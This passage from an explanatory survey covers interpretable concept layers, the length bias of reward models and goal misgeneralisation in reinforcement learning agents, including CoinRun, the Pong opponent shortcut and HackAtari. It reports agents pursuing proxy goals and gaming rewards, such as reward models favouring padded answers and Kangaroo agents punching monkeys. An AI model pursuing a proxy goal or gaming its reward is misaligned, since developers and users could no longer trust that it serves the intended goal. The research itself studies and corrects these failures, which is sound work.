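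The layer also restricts the model less than an ordinary bottleneck does. The remainder, ε, is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three together always add up to the original h. To discourage reliance on ε, training randomly drops it, with a probability of 0.3 in the later stages. Madsen and colleagues kept ε because removing it altogether made the model noticeably less capable. After the main training stages, concepts supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to word scores. That figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person can interpret.

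### The cost of the concept layer

To measure how the concept layer affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. They fitted a power law to the lowest loss achievable at each level of computation. By these fits, ten times as much computation lowers the loss of ordinary next-word models by 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For models that fill in masked words, the reductions are 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

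They describe the effect as a small offset that stays constant with scale. The concept models' faster improvement is probably partly an artefact. All the models used the same concept list, which accounts for about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size and 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest concept models start at a disadvantage. The best extrapolation from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

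The table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. It gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
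| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11% below the average of the others, and the instruction-tuned model about 26% below. These models differ in training data and methods as well as computation, so the comparison cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on scores. The pairs of smaller models are better suited to measuring that effect, but they provide no evidence about the wider gap after instruction tuning.

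### Correcting a concept model

The main experiments on Steerling-8B measure whether the model detects concepts in held-out text, whether predictions go through the concept layer, whether the named and unnamed parts overlap, and whether each concept's vector favours words that match its name. All four measures improved as the smaller models received more computation. However, the main experiments do not test the model under distribution shift or with a known spurious feature. As with image concepts, good results on held-out data of the same kind do not rule out shortcuts.

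The overlap between named and unnamed information also got worse in the last stage, instruction tuning, rising from 1.55 to 2.86. The overlap measure detects only linear relationships, so even a value of zero would not rule out leakage.

Correcting a shortcut found in the concept layer would require the model to respond when someone changes a concept, which it did not do automatically. Madsen and colleagues added concept vectors to the model's internal activity and had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the first training stage, the text averaged 1.07 for presence of the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, did not respond at any strength.

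Training the model on examples with inserted concepts then raised the ratings to 1.25 and 1.06. But this test measures adding a concept, while correcting a shortcut usually means removing one. The removal method lowers the scores of words associated with the concept. Suppressing "food" this way would make the model write less about food, but it would not necessarily stop "food" from activating "praise" in the earlier layers.

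### Reward models with separate scores

Readable scores could also help when developers train a language model on preferences. A reward model rates the language model's answers, and training favours answers with high ratings. Length is a common spurious feature here, because people often prefer longer answers for their content, and the reward model can learn to reward the length itself.

ArmoRM, a reward model that Haoxiang Wang, Wei Xiong and others introduced in 2024, scores 19 qualities separately, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then decides from the user's request how much each quality should count. Splitting the rating did not remove the preference for long answers, since most of the separate scores still rose with verbosity. It did give the researchers a number to subtract:

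r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score rᵢ′ was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference collection of answers. The separate scores made the bias visible and easy to reduce, but the researchers already knew what to look for. The correlation can return when the answers differ from those in the reference collection.

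## Reinforcement learning agents and goal misgeneralisation

A reward model that favours long answers can teach a language model to pad its answers, because the reward is wrong. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if something else always accompanied the reward in training. Researchers have studied this in video games, where they can separate the reward from what accompanied it and see which one the agent pursues.

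### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives the only reward, worth 10, for touching the coin, which ends the level. The coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

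The coin was in the same position in every level, although the layout varied. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and randomising a larger share of levels helped more. Exceptions were less effective in Waterbirds, where they make up 5% of the training images, possibly because 240 images are easier to memorise than 2,000 levels (2% of 100,000).

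In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn to rely on a proxy that is inexact even during training.

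In another game, the proxy was collecting keys, which the agent needed to open chests. The agent received a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted how much reward would follow. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall and an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. The actor had learned to move right and the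 critic to value the wall, although both had trained on the same reward. So even a critic with the correct goal might not be enough to give the actor that goal.

### Wrong goals and incompetence

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing another goal or may simply be playing badly. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

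p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first formula averages over possible goals R and assigns high probability to paths that lead efficiently to one of them. The second averages over fixed rules d, such as "turn left at a wall", that link observations to actions without any goal. The weights η express the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent receives little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device.

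The definition was tested on constructed paths in a 20 × 20 grid. For a path that led directly to the goal's former location, the first formula gave a probability about eight million times higher than the second did. For a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed, the method gave only a 7% probability that it came from a goal-directed agent. Large games have too many possible goals and rules for this calculation, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behaviour.

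### Colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the original comparison was uneven because the agent receives a reduced picture of the maze, in which lines were invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and, in this case, the training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, while several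 had no preference.

When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, however, many agents chose the line. A digital image stores separate brightness values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either the red or the green values. An agent that uses the green values detects little in a red line and goes to the gem instead. It can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, so it may choose between them by shape. An agent that uses the red values detects little in a green line.

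To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over a red line. The apparent general preference for colour was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel that could change if the agent were retrained with another seed.

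The researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, again varying only the seed. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Tests on one or two trained agents would probably miss such a rare preference.

### Preferences of 298 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns across many training histories. They trained 298 agents to reach goal objects in mazes. The goal objects were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, and some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. In the test, each agent met two objects at a time. The test added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 mazes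 with each pair.

Training did not specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents' preferences were thus mostly coherent, even for objects they had never seen in training.

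The researchers looked for patterns among the 108 agents that had trained without distractors:

- Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest.
- Preferences from the first stage persisted after training on a second goal, even for features that the second goal lacked.
- If both goals shared a feature, that feature gained value in the second stage, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

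The first pattern does not contradict the texture bias of image classifiers, because these objects differ only in outline and colour. The pattern is harder to compare with the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose agents looked for yellow or white objects, which show up in more than one colour channel. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed. Retraining might therefore change any one agent's preferences, but patterns that hold across 108 agents are less likely to be due to chance.

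### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each shape or colour. An object's features form a list φ of ones and zeros, and its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

The saliency matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The method simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. A second term, with weight τ, keeps its choices somewhat random. If there is no distractor and the simulation runs long enough, the goal's value settles at 1/τ, and the new numbers are

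w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Suppose shapes have a saliency of 2 and colours a saliency of 1, no feature affects another, 1/τ is 5, and all values start at zero. The agent trains on red crosses, then on red rings.

| Value of | After red crosses | After red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cross | 4 | 4 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 |
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 |
| Red ring | 1 | 5 |

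In the first stage, the red cross has to gain 5 points. The update divides them in proportion to the square of each feature's saliency, so the cross shape gets four times as much as the colour red. In the second stage, a red ring starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Only 4 points remain to be divided, so the ring shape gets 3.2 instead of the 4 it would have received without the earlier training, which resembles gradient starvation. The cross shape keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The simulated agent would therefore still choose a red cross over a red ring about 69% of the time, even though it trained most recently on rings.

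The method used the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents and predicted their choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. One alternative considered only the last goal and did worse, which confirms that earlier training matters. Another ignored the order of the goals and did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The method also predicted the choices of agents with two goals when the researchers fitted the constants only to agents with one.

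The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits coloured shapes but might not suit more complex goals. All the agents used the same kind of convolutional network, the same training algorithm and the same type of maze.

### From objects to a decision tree

These studies infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead designed agents whose decisions a person can read. Their agents, called SCoBots, apply the idea of a concept bottleneck in three steps:

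1. An object detector turns each frame of the game into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's type, present and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the relations.

In a skiing game, for example, the decision tree steers right if the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Such a tree is hard to train directly with reinforcement learning, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to choose actions from relations such as this distance, then used an algorithm called VIPER to turn the network into a tree.

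Without the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine Atari games. The neural networks did noticeably worse on only one, because a network can calculate distances from positions itself.

SCoBots calculate relations with fixed formulas, so training cannot add hidden information to their values, as it can in concept models for images. However, the researchers read the objects from the game's memory, with almost no errors. To imitate a realistic detector, they removed 5% of the objects at random and slightly shifted the positions of the others. The neural-network versions then learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo.

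Overall, SCoBots played at least as well as agents that learn from pixels. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SCoBots without human corrections averaged 17.2 and the pixel-based agents 16.4.

### The shortcut in Pong

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent's and hardly needs to track the ball.

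The decision tree showed that the SCoBot chose its moves largely from the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle was a more dependable guide than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen.

To confirm the shortcut, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents then played no better than random. The SCoBots' readable design had not prevented the shortcut, but it made the problem much easier to find. Heatmaps of the pixel-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were using the right information. A heatmap shows which objects matter but not how the agent uses them, while the tree showed the exact relation.

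SCoBots trained with the opponent removed from the list of objects could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and they scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, about the same as before. An extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball also produced agents that did not depend on the opponent.

Deleting the opponent did not require any training games in which the ball and the opponent's paddle moved separately, whereas last-layer retraining on Waterbirds needs pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. It did require someone to recognise the opponent as the problem, and the agent had to be able to win without information about it. A designer who knew about the shortcut could also have painted over the opponent in the pixels, so the readable tree was useful mainly for finding the shortcut.

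### The effects of human guidance

Delfosse and colleagues call a SCoBot "guided" when a person has removed some of its inputs or added rewards. Guidance raised the average score from 1,055 to 2,411 in Seaquest and from 2,777 to 4,050 in Kangaroo. But in Boxing, guided agents scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for unguided ones. For that game, people had removed the boxers' previous positions and other inputs, some of which may have been useful.

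Added rewards can also create new problems. In the skiing game, players have to pass between pairs of flags but are rewarded for this only at the end. The researchers added a reward based on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then rewarded speed as well. The guided agents averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for people. Agents without guidance averaged −23,004, which was worse than random play.

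In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Unguided agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. They were doing what the reward encouraged, so this is not goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues explain that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on. Guided SCoBots completed the level when they were rewarded for progress towards the joey.

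### Simplified Atari games

The Pong result raised the question of how common such shortcuts are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 changes to 33 Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier or alter only its appearance, and if an agent does worse on an easier game, greater difficulty cannot be the reason.

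In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and one change to the game stops all the cars. In Pong, a "lazy" opponent stands still while the ball is moving towards the agent, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

The researchers trained agents on the original games and then, without further training, tested them on about 30 changes across 17 games. Every type of agent did worse overall. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a more complex network, still scored above human experts on average, but it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games chosen for a comparison with people.

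For this comparison, 128 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a different maze.

The comparison somewhat favours the people. They always played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning while they played it. Many were also still beginners, and their average score as a group in ordinary Pong was −15. But practice alone is unlikely to explain the largest differences. When all the cars in Freeway were stopped, people's scores rose from about 18 to 36, while those of DQN, an older pixel-based agent, fell from 27 to 0.

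### Object masks in Atari

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that use object masks. Blüml and others had introduced this form of early masking, called OCCAM, in a separate 2025 paper. It is unrelated to the image classifier of the same name. One version keeps the appearance of the objects, and another, the binary mask, shows only where they are.

The table gives average scores on the original game and, after the arrow, on the changed version. All three agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

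| Game and change | People | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player in red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball in red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |
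| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |

Binary masks, which contain no colour, protected agents almost completely against colour changes. Object masks, which keep the objects' colours, gave less protection. Neither helped when objects stopped moving in Freeway or Frostbite. The zeros in Kangaroo are harder to interpret. An agent that has learned to earn points by punching monkeys can't do so when there are none, so the original reward may explain the zeros as much as any shortcut does.

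The masked agents did surprisingly well against the lazy opponent in Pong. Masks leave the opponent's paddle visible, so the agents could still use the shortcut, and it isn't clear why they relied on it less. IMPALA also did well in this test without masks, with its score falling only from 9 to 6.

Masks can also remove useful information. When the two boxers swapped their starting positions, the pixel-based agent's score fell from 99 to 57, while the masked agents fell to −53 and −65. Binary masks remove the colours that distinguish the boxers, but this cannot fully explain the result because the agent with object masks, which keep colour, also lost. The comparison is also uneven because the masked agents trained for 40 million frames and the pixel-based agent for 200 million.

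### How SCoBots performed

SCoBots had the smallest overall performance drop of the agents Blüml and colleagues tested, at 20%. They lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games used for the comparison with people. Like the other agents that work with objects, they were insensitive to colour changes but still had trouble with most gameplay changes. The size of the drop does not show how well an agent plays, because an agent that played poorly to begin with may have little performance to lose.

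If people had already corrected these SCoBots, the small drop could reflect what those people knew about the games as well as the design. Blüml and colleagues describe the agents as models "provided by the authors", so it is unclear whether they had been corrected. They may have been, because Delfosse and colleagues use the plain name "SCoBots" for the version guided by people. In that version, the agents for all nine games receive no colours, so a change of colour would not affect them. The Pong agent also receives no information about the opponent, so it could not follow the opponent's movements.

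However, the published corrections cannot account for all the results, because eight of the 15 games in the comparison do not appear in the original SCoBots paper. The 20% figure shows that the tested SCoBots were relatively robust, but not that a readable design is enough to make an agent robust. The best evidence on that point is still the original Pong experiment, in which both unguided SCoBots and pixel-based agents failed.

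### From games to language-model agents

None of the agents in these experiments is a language model, but Brown and Young chose to study successive goals because developers also train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates examples, and then receives rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks of its answers. If early goals persist in language models as they did in the mazes, later training could add the intended goal without removing an earlier one. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly, but it doesn't show whether early goals persist through later training.

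Language models differ from the maze agents, which began with random weights and received a reward for reaching one kind of object at a time. A language model has learned about many possible goals before reinforcement learning begins, and its instructions can name the intended one, whereas the CoinRun agent could not be told to get the coin. Instructions help only if the model has learned to follow them even when they conflict with the behaviour that usually earned a reward. If following instructions and repeating that behaviour always led to the same action in training, the reward did not favour either.

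The effect of random seeds may be more likely to carry over to language models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite an earlier study in which language models retrained with different seeds varied in a measure of gender bias, with some clear outliers. The study did not measure goals, but it suggests that a single language model may also be unrepresentative of the models its training procedure produces. Retraining the largest models hundreds of times to check would cost too much.

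The repair that worked in Pong would be hard to apply elsewhere. A SCoBot's decisions depend on a short list of objects and relations, so a person can read the list and delete an entry. Delfosse and colleagues note that this format cannot yet represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, another Atari game. An agent that writes software or uses websites deals with far more kinds of things than such a list could cover. Concept layers for language models have longer lists, but they also let through information outside the named concepts, so deleting an entry may not remove the shortcut. Gradient routing needs no such list, but someone has to know before training begins which goal to separate.
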